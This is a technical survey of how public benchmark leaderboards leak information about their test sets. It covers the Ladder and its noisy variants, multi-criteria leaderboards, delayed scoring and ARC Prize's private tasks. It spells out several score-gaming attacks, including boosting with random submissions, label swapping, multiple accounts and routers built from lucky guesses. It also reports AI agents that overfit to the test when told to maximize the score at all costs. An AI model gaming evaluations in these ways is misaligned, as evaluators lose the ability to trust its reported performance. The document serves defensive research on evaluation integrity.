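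The step of 0.05 isn't quite the best choice. A step of 0.025 lowers the total to about 0.075, while a step of 0.01 raises it to about 0.091 because it allows many more histories. Blum and Hardt's encoding is also a little wasteful, and counting the histories exactly reduces the bound for a step of 0.05 from 0.086 to about 0.07.

These are all worst-case bounds that hold against every possible strategy, so a particular attack may gain much less. With 1,000 submissions on this test, the simple boosting attack would gain about 2 points, compared with the first row's bound of 24. The Ladder's bound of 9 points is too loose to certify a ranking when the leading models are a fraction of a point apart. The bounds are more useful for comparing rules. At the same nominal resolution of 0.05, withholding scores that aren't clear improvements lowers the bound from 15 points to 9.

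### A simulated attack and a replayed competition

An organizer rarely knows the right step before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt offer a parameter-free version that sets the margin from the data. It reports a new error rate only if that rate is lower than the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. This is roughly a significance test at the 0.15 level, although the usual interpretation does not hold when a developer keeps adapting to the results. Both of their experiments used this version.

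The first experiment simulated the boosting attack on 12,000 random labels, with 4,000 used for the public leaderboard and the other 8,000 for a fresh test. An ordinary leaderboard was tested with scores rounded to 0.00001 and to 1/√4,000 (about 0.016), and results were averaged over five runs. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's performance, which stayed near 50% on the fresh test. Even with the coarser rounding, it overstated performance more than the Ladder did.

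Blum and Hardt strengthened the attack against the Ladder by keeping only the lists that set a new record, since the attacker learns nothing about the quality of the others. Even so, the reported score stayed within the range that the best of k random lists would reach by chance. For 1,000 lists on 4,000 labels, that is about 52.6%, compared with about 61% for the original attack on exact scores. Records become rare as the best score rises, so the attacker soon runs out of lists to combine. On average, 1,000 random lists set only seven or eight records, even if a new record doesn't have to beat the old one by a minimum margin.

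In the second experiment, Blum and Hardt measured how much the Ladder would harm honest competitors. They replayed submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The contest had 200 teams, 3,600 public test items and 8,400 private ones, and they could process 1,785 of its 1,830 submissions. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the public top ten, the submission in fifth place fell to seventh, and those in sixth and seventh each moved up one. In the private top ten, the submissions in sixth and eighth place swapped.

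The Ladder's changes to the ranking were no larger than chance could explain. When Blum and Hardt tested the public top ten on the private data, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader after a correction for multiple comparisons. An ordinary leaderboard already ranked most of these submissions by luck, so the Ladder lost little by ranking some of them differently.

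The replay provides little evidence of how well the Ladder prevents overfitting, because that contest had hardly any. It also can't show how teams would have behaved under the Ladder, because they had already seen Kaggle's detailed scores when they made these submissions. With fewer scores, they might have found fewer good ideas.

### Searching with one bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues tested that possibility with AI agents instead of people. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus machine-learning tasks on eight datasets, including image classification and language modeling. Some agents saw the full score of every model they trained. Others saw a single bit showing whether the latest model had improved on the best so far. On all eight datasets, the agents that saw a single bit did as well as the others or slightly better on data that neither group had seen.

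The single bit was enough because the agents mostly chose between quite different approaches with large effects. The result may not hold in the last stage of a contest, when teams compete over tenths of a point. It also shows only what the agents lost under the restriction, not whether the restriction prevents overfitting, since the agents with full scores didn't overfit either.

In this version of the Ladder, Bertran and colleagues replaced the margin with a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 test items and a 5% failure probability divided equally among the seven improvements, the history-counting formula bounds the error of the seventh improvement at 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for classification tasks gave error margins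 between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the stage of the search. The actual gaps between scores on the test and on unseen data were between 0 and 1.9 points.

History counting may also help explain why Recht and colleagues and Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting on ordinary leaderboards. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work. Bertran and colleagues add that good strategies may be describable in a few words, which would leave few to choose among. They had an agent summarize each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the test. At 38 of 41 stages, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

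Agents that were given direct access to the test examples and told to maximize the score at all costs did overfit. At 38 of 102 stages, their test result was more than 10% better than their result on unseen data. Modest overfitting in normal use is therefore weak evidence that a leaderboard will hold up against someone determined to exploit it.

### Small tests and swapped labels

The Ladder relies on a step that is large compared with luck but small compared with real progress. On a short test, such a step may not exist. With 100 items, luck typically moves the score of a random list by five points. A step of one point would let most lucky gains through, and a step of ten points would hide most real ones. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Elias Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2016) reports an attack that makes the Ladder overfit severely when the sample is small.

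Guaranteeing precise scores takes a very long test. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.1 requires about 1,000 items and an error of 0.01 about a million, which few competitions could set aside. These estimates are too low because they leave out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, Zheng's full inequality gives about 22 million items for an error of 0.01. That many would be enough, but fewer might also work, and Zheng knows of no attack that does as much damage as the bound permits.

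The parameter-free version has a more specific flaw. Zheng starts with a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. If a swap corrects both labels, the error rate falls by 2/n. The two submissions differ on only two items, so the standard deviation s is tiny and the required margin s/√n is only about 1.4/n. The leaderboard therefore reports the improvement, and the attacker keeps the swap and tries another. A longer test doesn't help, because the gain and the margin shrink together. On a test with more than 400 items, a fixed step of 0.01 would hide any single swap made to the list that set the reported best, even allowing for the rounding of that result.

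An organizer who wants an automatic margin could set a minimum for it. The organizer would again have to choose a step in advance, but even a rough choice would block this attack.

### Extra accounts and exact ranks

The Ladder normally keeps a separate record for each team, so a person with several accounts gets several sets of replies. Zheng extends the proof to a participant with M accounts and obtains an error of order

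(M · log(k) / n)^(1/3).

Extra submissions from one account raise the bound only slightly, because k is inside the logarithm. The number of accounts, M, is outside it, so eight times as many accounts double the bound. If the attacker opens a new account for every submission, each submission is the first from its account and gets a score, so the Ladder works just like an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's simulation on 1,000 labels, a boosting attack of this kind raised the score from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. It was more efficient than the original attack because it reversed every label in the lists that scored below 50% instead of discarding those lists.

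Blum and Hardt anticipated the problem and suggested keeping one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. The organizer compares a new submission with first place, then second place and so on, until the submission clearly beats one of them. Opening a new account then no longer lets a team start over. However, a beginner would have to beat somebody else's score by the full step to get any feedback.

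Exact ranks can reveal the correct labels even if the leaderboard shows no scores. Zheng describes an attack with two accounts, A and B. The attacker submits a random list of labels from A, changes one label, and submits the new list from B. If B ranks above A, the new label is correct, and if B ranks below A, the original was. The attacker then changes another label in the better list and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account moves ahead, the new label is correct, and if it doesn't, the old one was. Each label takes one submission, so about 4,000 submissions are enough for a perfect score on 4,000 items.

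A leaderboard therefore has to rank teams as tied when their displayed scores are equal. Sorting teams by unrounded scores, as the FrontierOR contest does, would undo much of the Ladder's protection.

### Adding noise

Hardt shows that another attack works against the Ladder with only one account. The boosting attack stalls because random lists soon stop setting records. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can avoid this by first answering them wrongly, then correcting a few at a time, just enough to bring each new submission close to the next reporting threshold. Whether the leaderboard reports a new score then depends on the random guesses on the remaining items, so the attacker learns whether those guesses were better than average.

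Each useful reply uses up about one step of improvement, so the attacker gets about 1/η of them. With that many useful lists, the gain from a majority vote is of order √(1/(ηn)). At the step size that minimizes the Ladder's bound, this gain is about n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, the same order as the bound. Hardt proves that the limit applies to all "faithful" rules, which, when they report a change, usually report a value close to the actual test result. The Ladder and its parameter-free version are both faithful, so a better guarantee requires a rule that is not.

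Hardt's alternative, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise. It reports a change when

R_S(f_t) + ξ_t < R_{t−1} − λ + ξ,

where λ is the step and ξ_t and ξ are random numbers that the developer doesn't see. The new result is R_S(f_t) plus another random number, and after each change the rule draws a new value of ξ. The noise limits how much any single test item can affect what the developer sees. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

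Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Shaky Ladder's error is of order n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. Halving the error therefore requires a test about 5.7 times as long, rather than eight times. Hardt conjectures that n^(−0.5) is achievable, but shows that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would improve the best known solution to the harder problem of scoring every submission accurately.

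The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest at the size of real competitions. For 100,000 items, 1,000 submissions and the settings Hardt uses in the proof, the guaranteed error is about 1.1. Since an error rate can't be higher than 1, the guarantee rules nothing out. Hardt says the settings suit the proof and may not be good choices in practice.

Simulations are more encouraging. Hardt ran the majority-vote attack 100 times at each of several noise levels. Noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the attack's effect. On a test with 100,000 items, that standard deviation is just under one point, which many organizers could accept. On 4,000 items it is 4.7 points, which would make the order of close competitors almost random.

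### Use in a real competition

At least one competition has used a rule of this kind. The IDG-DREAM challenge asked teams to predict how strongly drug-like compounds bind to kinases, a family of enzymes involved in many cancers. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*, by the organizers Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021), describes a practice phase in which each team could submit once a day for 60 days. The organizers scored these submissions with a modified form of LadderBoot, a variant of the Ladder from Neto and colleagues' work on small samples.

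When a team submitted a new prediction, the software compared it with the team's previous one on 10,000 random resamples of the test data, a technique called bootstrapping. It used these comparisons to calculate a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the evidence favors one prediction over the other. The team saw an updated score only if the factor was greater than 3 in favor of the new prediction.

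This approach suits a small test. The challenge's first test set contained only 430 measurements, and a fixed step would have been hard to choose. Bootstrapping estimates how much luck affects each comparison. But Hardt points out that LadderBoot has no proven error bound better than the Ladder's. The challenge also doesn't show how much overfitting the rule prevented, because the rule applied to every team in the practice phase. The organizers chose the winners using 394 new measurements, so a team that had overfitted in practice would have gained nothing from it.

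The rule has not become standard even within the DREAM series. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 DREAM challenge in which teams saw ordinary scores on 13% of the test data. The organizers relied on a limit of 20 submissions a week and kept the other 87% for the final evaluation.

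## Publishing scores on several criteria

People choosing a model for their own work often care more about some abilities than others, so many benchmarks publish separate results for areas such as reasoning and translation, which users can weight as they like. This weakens the Ladder's protection. On a single ranking, the Ladder can withhold most scores because few submissions clearly beat the previous best. When users choose their own weightings, many more submissions are the best so far for some user, and a leaderboard that serves them all has to reveal something about each of those submissions. Allouah and Duchi worked out how much larger the test then has to be.

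### More ways to be best

Suppose a leaderboard covers coding and translation, and three models arrive in this order:

| Model | Coding error | Translation error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If only the average counts, B only matches A, and C improves on both. But a user who cares only about translation prefers B to A by 40 points, and a user who cares equally about both criteria prefers C to either by 10 points. Each model is therefore the best under some weighting when it arrives.

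Allouah and Duchi measure this effect with a quantity they call frontier capacity. A model's profile is its list of error rates, one for each criterion. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats all the earlier ones by at least a chosen margin under some allowed weighting. In symbols, every profile b_t after the first needs a weighting w_t, with weights that add up to 1, such that

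w_t · (b_s − b_t) ≥ γ for every s < t,

where γ is the margin. A, B and C form a sequence of length three at a margin of 10 points. Under a fixed average, only A and C would count.

With one fixed weighting, the error can fall by at least 10 points only ten times between 100% and 0%, so the capacity at that margin is 11. If users can pick any one of ten criteria but can't combine them, each criterion allows ten improvements and the capacity is 101. If users can combine the criteria freely, capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

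To see why, suppose each model has a 20% error rate on five of the ten criteria and 40% on the other five. There are 252 ways to choose the five strong criteria, so there are 252 possible models. A user who weights one model's strong criteria equally and ignores the rest gets an error rate of 20% from that model and at least 24% from any other. Each of the 252 models is therefore the best for some user, by at least 4 percentage points, even though they all have the same average error rate across the ten criteria.

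### How large the test has to be

Suppose the organizer fixes the accuracy that the leaderboard must achieve and the chance of failure. For k submissions and d criteria that users can combine freely, Allouah and Duchi show that the required number of test items lies between

c · [log k + min(√k, e^(cd))] and C · min(e^(Cd) · (log k + d), √k),

where c and C are constants with unspecified values. For any fixed number of criteria, the test has to grow only like log k, as it does under the original Ladder. But each extra criterion multiplies the requirement, and once the number of criteria is around log k, the test has to grow like √k. If the number of submissions rises from a thousand to a million, log k doubles, while √k becomes about 32 times as large.

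The formula's constants are unspecified, so nobody can use it to calculate how many criteria make a particular benchmark unsafe. But it shows that the number can be small, because the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14.

The proof shows how an attacker can use the leaderboard to learn about the test. The attacker prepares a list of profiles like the 252 above, each of which wins under a known weighting. The attacker then mixes some guesses into each submission, which can move its error by up to 1 point in either direction. The submission has a 4-point lead under its own weighting, so it still wins and the leaderboard has to show its score. If the expected error was 20% and the leaderboard shows 19.7%, the attacker learns that the guesses did better than chance. The original Ladder would have hidden nearly all such results. The attack works even if the organizer fixes the whole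 list of weightings before the first submission.

Allouah and Duchi simulated this attack on a test of 2,000 items with up to 4,096 submissions, and combined the lucky guesses by majority vote, as in the boosting attack. With 4,096 submissions, the leaderboard's error was more than four times as large with changing weightings as with one fixed weighting. The error grew with the number of criteria up to 36, at which point the attacker could see the result of every random guesser, so more criteria gave no further information.

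Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't solve the problem. The attacker can submit two models with the same profile, one containing the guesses and the other built to have a known error rate. The winner shows whether the guesses' error rate is above or below the known one. The attacker then repeats the comparison with a known rate at the midpoint of the remaining range, using a fresh profile from the list so that no earlier submission can win. Six comparisons narrow a range of 2 points to about 0.03, if the leaderboard always picks the right winner. This takes more submissions than reading the scores directly, but the required test size still grows like √k.

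Bertran and colleagues could safely give their agents one bit per submission because they used a single score and allowed only seven improvements. A cap that low would be hard to keep on a leaderboard with ten criteria, where hundreds of submissions may each be the best for somebody.

### What the Frontier Ladder releases

Extending the Ladder to several criteria can lose good models if the organizer reports a submission only when it clearly improves on the best score under the weighting a user has just asked for. If B arrives while the leaderboard is showing results for coding alone, the rule discards it because it is 40 points worse than A on coding. The next user, who asks about translation, then sees A as the best model, with an error of 50% instead of B's 10%.

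Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder checks all the allowed weightings at once:

1. Start with a set that contains one imaginary profile, with an error of 100% on every criterion.
2. For each new submission, find the weighting under which it would improve most on the best profile in the set.
3. Add random noise to that improvement and compare it with a margin. If it falls short, leave the set unchanged.
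4. If it passes, add noise to each of the submission's error rates and put the noisy profile in the set.
5. When a user chooses a weighting, report the best score in the set under that weighting.

The noise serves the same purpose as in Hardt's Shaky Ladder. The organizer can also publish the whole set so that users can apply their own weightings. The guarantee still needs a test of the same order of size.

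The guarantee requires a much larger test as criteria are added. For a fixed number of criteria d, and ignoring logarithmic factors, achieving an error of ε requires on the order of (1/ε)^(d/2 + 2) items. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items with one criterion, which matches the Shaky Ladder, but 16 times as many with four criteria and 128 times as many with ten. When frontier capacity is very large, the organizer does better to ignore the profiles and add noise to every answer, which requires a test of order √k. It is an open question whether a simpler rule could preserve useful comparisons at realistic test sizes.

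### An attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked leaderboards built from the published results of four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two models that tended to fail on different questions, such as Grok 4 and o3 for HELM Capabilities. They created thousands of random routers, each of which sends each question to one of the two models with equal odds. A router's expected score is halfway between the two models' scores, but some routers do better by luck. They kept the lucky ones and built a final router that sends each question to the model most of them chose.

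The attacker saw one of two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard released a router's average error only if that error was lower than the best so far. With Pareto feedback, it released a router's error on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The routers and their order were the same in both cases. Each benchmark had 250 trials. Each trial randomly split the questions again into a reused part, which produced the feedback, and a held-out part for checking the results.

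| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Router results released per trial, Pareto | Router results released per trial, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 1,018 | 2.2 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 12,964 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 1,787 | 1.8 |

Pareto feedback gave the attacker hundreds or thousands of results to combine, while single-score feedback gave about two or fewer. This happened even though Pareto feedback withholds any submission that an earlier one beats outright.

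For each trial, the researchers recorded the largest gap between the best average published on the leaderboard and the best average on the held-out questions. The 90th percentile of this gap, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.36 percentage points with Pareto feedback and 4.14 with single-score feedback. They also counted false winners, which are final routers that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. On average, 95.2% of final routers were false winners with Pareto feedback and 48.5% with single-score feedback. No final router deserved first place. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, the final router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

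A false-winner rate of 48.5% is still high, and the rate varies across benchmarks from 0.8% to 76%. The lowest rate comes from HELM Lite, where only two routers set a record in all 250 trials. On the other benchmarks, the records came from the luckiest of many random routers, so even a vote among two of them started with an inflated score.

A margin helped both kinds of leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi required each new submission to beat every earlier one by more than 0.5 points, either on the average or, for Pareto feedback, under at least one weighting. On HELM Capabilities, with 32,768 submissions, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with single-score feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the false-winner rate further. But toward the top of the tested range, which went up to 20 points, the scores published under Pareto feedback became less accurate again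 on three of the four benchmarks, because the leaderboard did not publish real improvements.

### Evidence from ordinary development

These experiments show that a leaderboard with several criteria is vulnerable, but not how often ordinary development exploits the weakness. The attack chooses at random between two existing models, which is not how anyone builds a useful one, and Allouah and Duchi picked pairs of models that suited it. The reassuring evidence from ImageNet, Kaggle and Bertran and colleagues' agents comes from work guided mainly by a single score, so it may not apply to a developer who checks ten separate results after every change and keeps whatever looks promising on any of them.

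The private testing described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that some developers will submit many variants when a high rank is valuable. That is a reason to take the vulnerability seriously, although choosing the best of 27 scores is much simpler than combining thousands of profiles.

To measure the risk, Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh items. Where fresh items are scarce, it might help to check whether a new agent can match a score when given a short summary of the strategy, as Bertran and colleagues did. When they deliberately induced overfitting, the new agent failed to match the score at all 38 overfitted stages and at only 6 of the other 64. An evaluator could apply this test to a claimed gain on each criterion, but it has been tried only on single scores.

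### What the evaluator can give up

The simplest defense is to publish one ranking with a fixed weighting and keep the results for each criterion private, because anyone who has them can calculate the combined score under any weighting. The Ladder then works as before.

Combining several criteria into a single ranking most harms users whose needs differ from the chosen weighting. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes on 53 models from Chatbot Arena and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. Someone looking for a model to help with legal documents therefore gets a ranking strongly influenced by programmers. The data also contained more than 1,000 simple greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases, so the ranking partly reflects choices that were probably arbitrary. Jung and colleagues built an interface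 that lets users select and weight types of prompt, using detail that a fixed ranking removes. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a single quality score can systematically misrepresent users who favor different behavior.

A task's influence on the overall ranking can also change while its weight stays fixed. Suppose a benchmark averages several tasks, and half of the labels in one two-choice task are replaced with coin flips. The models' relative abilities at that task haven't changed, but the expected differences between their scores on it are halved, so the task counts for half as much in the ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested changes of this kind on seven benchmarks that average scores, and added irrelevant models to eleven that combine ranks.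 The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more such changes could reorder the overall ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow*, arguing that the worst problems in combining several measures often come from pathological examples and identifying conditions that avoid them.

An organizer can compromise between publishing one ranking and letting users weight the criteria freely by offering a short menu of weightings or publishing fewer criteria. At a margin of 10 points, each weighting adds at most ten to the frontier capacity, so a menu of five has a capacity of at most 51. Such a menu is a much smaller concession than letting users combine ten criteria freely, and it would serve the most common needs. People with unusual needs would still be poorly served, as would developers who want to know where their models are weak. If the organizer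 drops a criterion, developers also have less reason to improve on it.

Larger margins keep all the criteria but withhold small gains. This hurts developers who make steady progress in small steps, and users who would have benefited from the better model. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a strict margin on a single score in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. An AI agent proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and learned only which change, if any, the evaluator had accepted. The evaluator required stronger evidence as the rounds and accepted changes accumulated. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under some of the other methods they tested were not real improvements. Their method accepted only real improvements, and the final program's accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

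The cost appears late in a long search. The smallest improvement that their method can reliably detect is about

√(2q · ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of test items, q is the share of items on which the old and new versions get different results, and δ is the error allowance for that comparison, which shrinks over time. With 10,000 items, a q of 10% and an overall error allowance of 5%, the threshold is about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, it is about 3.1 points. With several criteria there are more possible histories to guard against, so the same level of protection would generally need still larger margins.

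Adding test items is the only one of these remedies that doesn't reduce what users can see. The organizer pays for the new items, which are most expensive in specialist fields, where an expert has to write and check each question. A benchmark with a few hundred questions per criterion is unlikely to reach the size that the worst-case guarantees require, so its organizer will usually have to restrict the comparisons as well.

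## Delaying scores and keeping some back

A developer can learn from a score only if it arrives before the next submission. An evaluator can therefore limit feedback by controlling when developers see scores, even if it eventually releases them all in full. Computer scientists measure this feedback in rounds of adaptivity. A new round begins each time developers see some scores and can use them to choose their next submissions.

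### Counting rounds

Suppose developers send in 1,000 submissions over a year. If each score comes back at once, there can be 1,000 rounds, because every submission can build on all the earlier ones. If the evaluator releases scores once a quarter, there are only four, because developers choose each quarter's submissions without knowing how the others in that quarter did. Blum and Hardt report that an algorithm from earlier work keeps the error of its scores to the order of

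√(r · log(k) / n)

for r rounds, k submissions and n test items. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, and ignoring constants, this is about 0.05 for four releases a year and 0.19 for 52.

The simplest way to get a bound of this form is to divide the items into r equal parts and use a new part for each release. The scores from one part carry no information about the items in the others, so developers in each round choose their submissions independently of the items used to score them. The drawback is that each release is scored on only n/r items. The usual error for k submissions chosen in advance is of order √(log(k)/n), and replacing n with n/r gives the formula above.

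| Releases a year | Error bound, ignoring constants | Items per release | Typical luck in a score near 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 0.9 points |
| 12 | 0.09 | 833 | 1.6 points |
| 52 | 0.19 | 192 | 3.3 points |

The Ladder's bound for the same test is about 0.12, again ignoring constants, and doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so splitting the test gives a smaller bound than the Ladder for up to about 20 releases a year.

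If the evaluator delays scores but keeps using the same items, the formula no longer applies. The boosting attack needs only two rounds, one for the random lists and one for their majority vote. With 1,000 submissions on 10,000 two-choice items, it would inflate the score by about seven points, while the formula gives an error of less than four points for two releases. Delay alone works better against step-by-step tuning, in which each change builds on the result of the last.

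### Limits on submissions

A limit on submissions reduces the number of scores a developer can combine. The boosting attack would gain about 1.8 points on a test of 10,000 two-choice items under the IDG-DREAM challenge's limit of one submission a day for 60 days, compared with about 7 points with 1,000 submissions. Honest teams lose relatively little if they can set aside some of their training data and test most of their ideas on it.

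A daily or weekly limit controls the pace of feedback but not the total. If the evaluator keeps the same items for several years, a modest daily allowance can add up to thousands of scores. Computing time can also act as a limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes two entries to the 2026 ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest. One ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors and the other for nine hours on one.

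### A public score and a final private one

Kaggle bases its public scores and its delayed private ranking on separate items, and ARC Prize runs its contests on Kaggle this way. Each of the original ARC tasks shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest, or about ten each. Under ARC Prize's rules, 120 "semi-private" tasks determined the public standings, and 120 separate private tasks determined the prizes.

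In 2026, ARC Prize began requiring participants to publish their solutions before they received official private scores. Submissions closed on November 2, and the results came out on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports winning private scores of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles, and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive games. Frieder's best public score on ARC-AGI-3 was 75.56%. If that submission also counted in the final ranking, it scored at least three points lower on the private games. With only 55 private games, luck could easily explain a drop of that size, as could a difference in difficulty.

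For this to work, teams must commit to their final submissions before they see private scores. If the organizer gave each team the best private score among all its entries, teams with more entries would have more chances to get lucky. Keeping tasks back also makes each score less precise. Luck typically moves a score near 50% by about 3.2 points on 240 tasks and about 4.6 points on 120.

### Hidden items with immediate scores

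Hiding test items and delaying scores are separate defenses, and an evaluator can do the first without the second.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle high-risk mental health conversations, and scored 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated patients. It keeps the prompts, scoring examples and transcripts private, but updates its public leaderboard continuously. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) does the same with a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, releasing only sample items that the live test doesn't use. Developers can't train on either test directly, but they can still see whether a new version scored better than the last. They will get few rounds of feedback if they have to release a model to get it scored, but may get many if they can submit private variants, as on Chatbot Arena.

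Delaying scores doesn't work if developers have the questions and answers, because they can calculate the scores themselves. In the usual Kaggle contest, participants have the questions but not the answers, and they submit a list of predicted labels. ARC Prize participants submit a program that runs without internet access, so they don't see the hidden questions either. The boosting attack is also much less practical in the ARC Prize, because a random guess at a whole grid is almost never right.

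### How exposure spreads answers

Examiners who reuse questions have a similar problem, because candidates who have taken a test can tell others what was on it. A question's exposure rate is the share of candidates who see it. Examiners can lower this rate by drawing each test from a larger pool, and can retire questions that too many people have seen.

Suppose each candidate gets 40 questions drawn at random from a pool of 400, so the exposure rate is 10%. Twenty candidates each remember ten questions and share them. Because their memories overlap, they reveal about

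1 − (1 − 10/400)²⁰ ≈ 40%

of the pool. A later candidate who has learned all the leaked answers will recognize about 16 of the 40 questions. If L is the share of leaked questions and p is the share that the candidate would have answered correctly anyway, the expected gain is

L · (1 − p).

A candidate who would normally score 60% gains 16 points, and one who would score 30% gains 28. Memorized answers therefore raise weak candidates' scores most and narrow the differences between candidates. With a pool of 4,000 questions, the same twenty people would reveal only about 5% of it, and the 60% candidate would gain two points.

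Retiring questions limits the damage but uses them up quickly. If the examiner retires each question after 50 candidates have seen it, a 40-question test needs 40/50, or 0.8, new questions per candidate. Testing 10,000 people would take 8,000 questions.

Counting views is less useful for AI models, because a company that keeps a single copy of a question can train on it as often as it likes. When ARC Prize tests AI companies' models, its semi-private tasks pass through the companies' servers. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize therefore requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time.

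### Replacing part of the test

LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, replaces its questions gradually. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a plan to replace one sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test changes about every six months. *Position* (2026) gives the same schedule. The first updates were uneven. One added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the next replaced 132.

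Partial replacement removes score inflation slowly. Suppose a developer has gained three points by tuning to the current questions, and the evaluator replaces the oldest sixth each month. Each update removes about half a point, so the gain takes six months to disappear. In the meantime, the developer can start tuning to the new questions. Each question stays in use for about six releases, far fewer than on a permanent test but more than if the evaluator used each question once.

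New questions also make scores from different months hard to compare. If a sixth of the questions are replaced and a model scores 12 points lower on the new ones than on those they replaced, its overall score falls by two points even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can correct for this by retesting older models on the new questions, if those models are still available.

### ARC Prize's private tasks

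The four main ARC competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for both interim feedback and the final ranking. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) calls each of the roughly 10,000 reported scores "a potential channel for information leakage, however small."

On a test of 100 tasks, solving one more raises the score by about one point. If a team adds a routine for mirror symmetry and its score goes up by a point, one of the hidden tasks probably involves symmetry, and the team may benefit from improving the routine. From thousands of scores, participants could learn a good deal about the tasks without seeing any of them.

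The organizers concluded that this created a substantial risk of tuning to the 100 tasks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes their view more strongly, saying they suggested the test was already overfit. The published scores don't show much overfitting. The team that won in 2024 scored 53.5% on the reused tasks and 56% on 100 semi-private tasks the organizers introduced that year. Overfitting would tend to make the first score higher than the second. But luck typically moves a score in this range by about five points on 100 tasks, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison can't rule out moderate overfitting.

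Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison with public tasks. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the program that won in 2020 scores 39% on public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. The general-purpose models Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o also score lower on the semi-private tasks, dropping from 21% to 14% and from 9% to 5%. The public tasks were probably easier, so tuning to them would explain at most part of the winning program's drop.

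The organizers made several changes for later versions:

- **Separate tasks for feedback and prizes.** ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks for each purpose. Chollet and colleagues tested the tasks on people and matched the sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.
- **Less feedback for AI companies.** ARC Prize's policy says that its evaluations are not a development tool and that companies shouldn't expect repeated cycles of optimization.
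- **Regular replacement.** ARC Prize now plans a new version about once a year. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year it will use ARC-AGI-2 in an official Kaggle contest.
- **Private tasks that differ from the public ones.** *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The hidden games deliberately share few of their rules with the public games.

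Because ARC-AGI-2 ran for two years, the 2026 entrants could learn something from the 2025 results about which methods worked on the private tasks. If those tasks stayed the same, this was one extra round of feedback. The top private score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, a gain far too large to attribute to the release of the 2025 results.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. It accepts new scores only if the two are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit is strict for a test of 120 tasks. If the tasks were a simple random sample, luck alone would put about half of honest scores near 50% outside the limit, even if the public score were exact.

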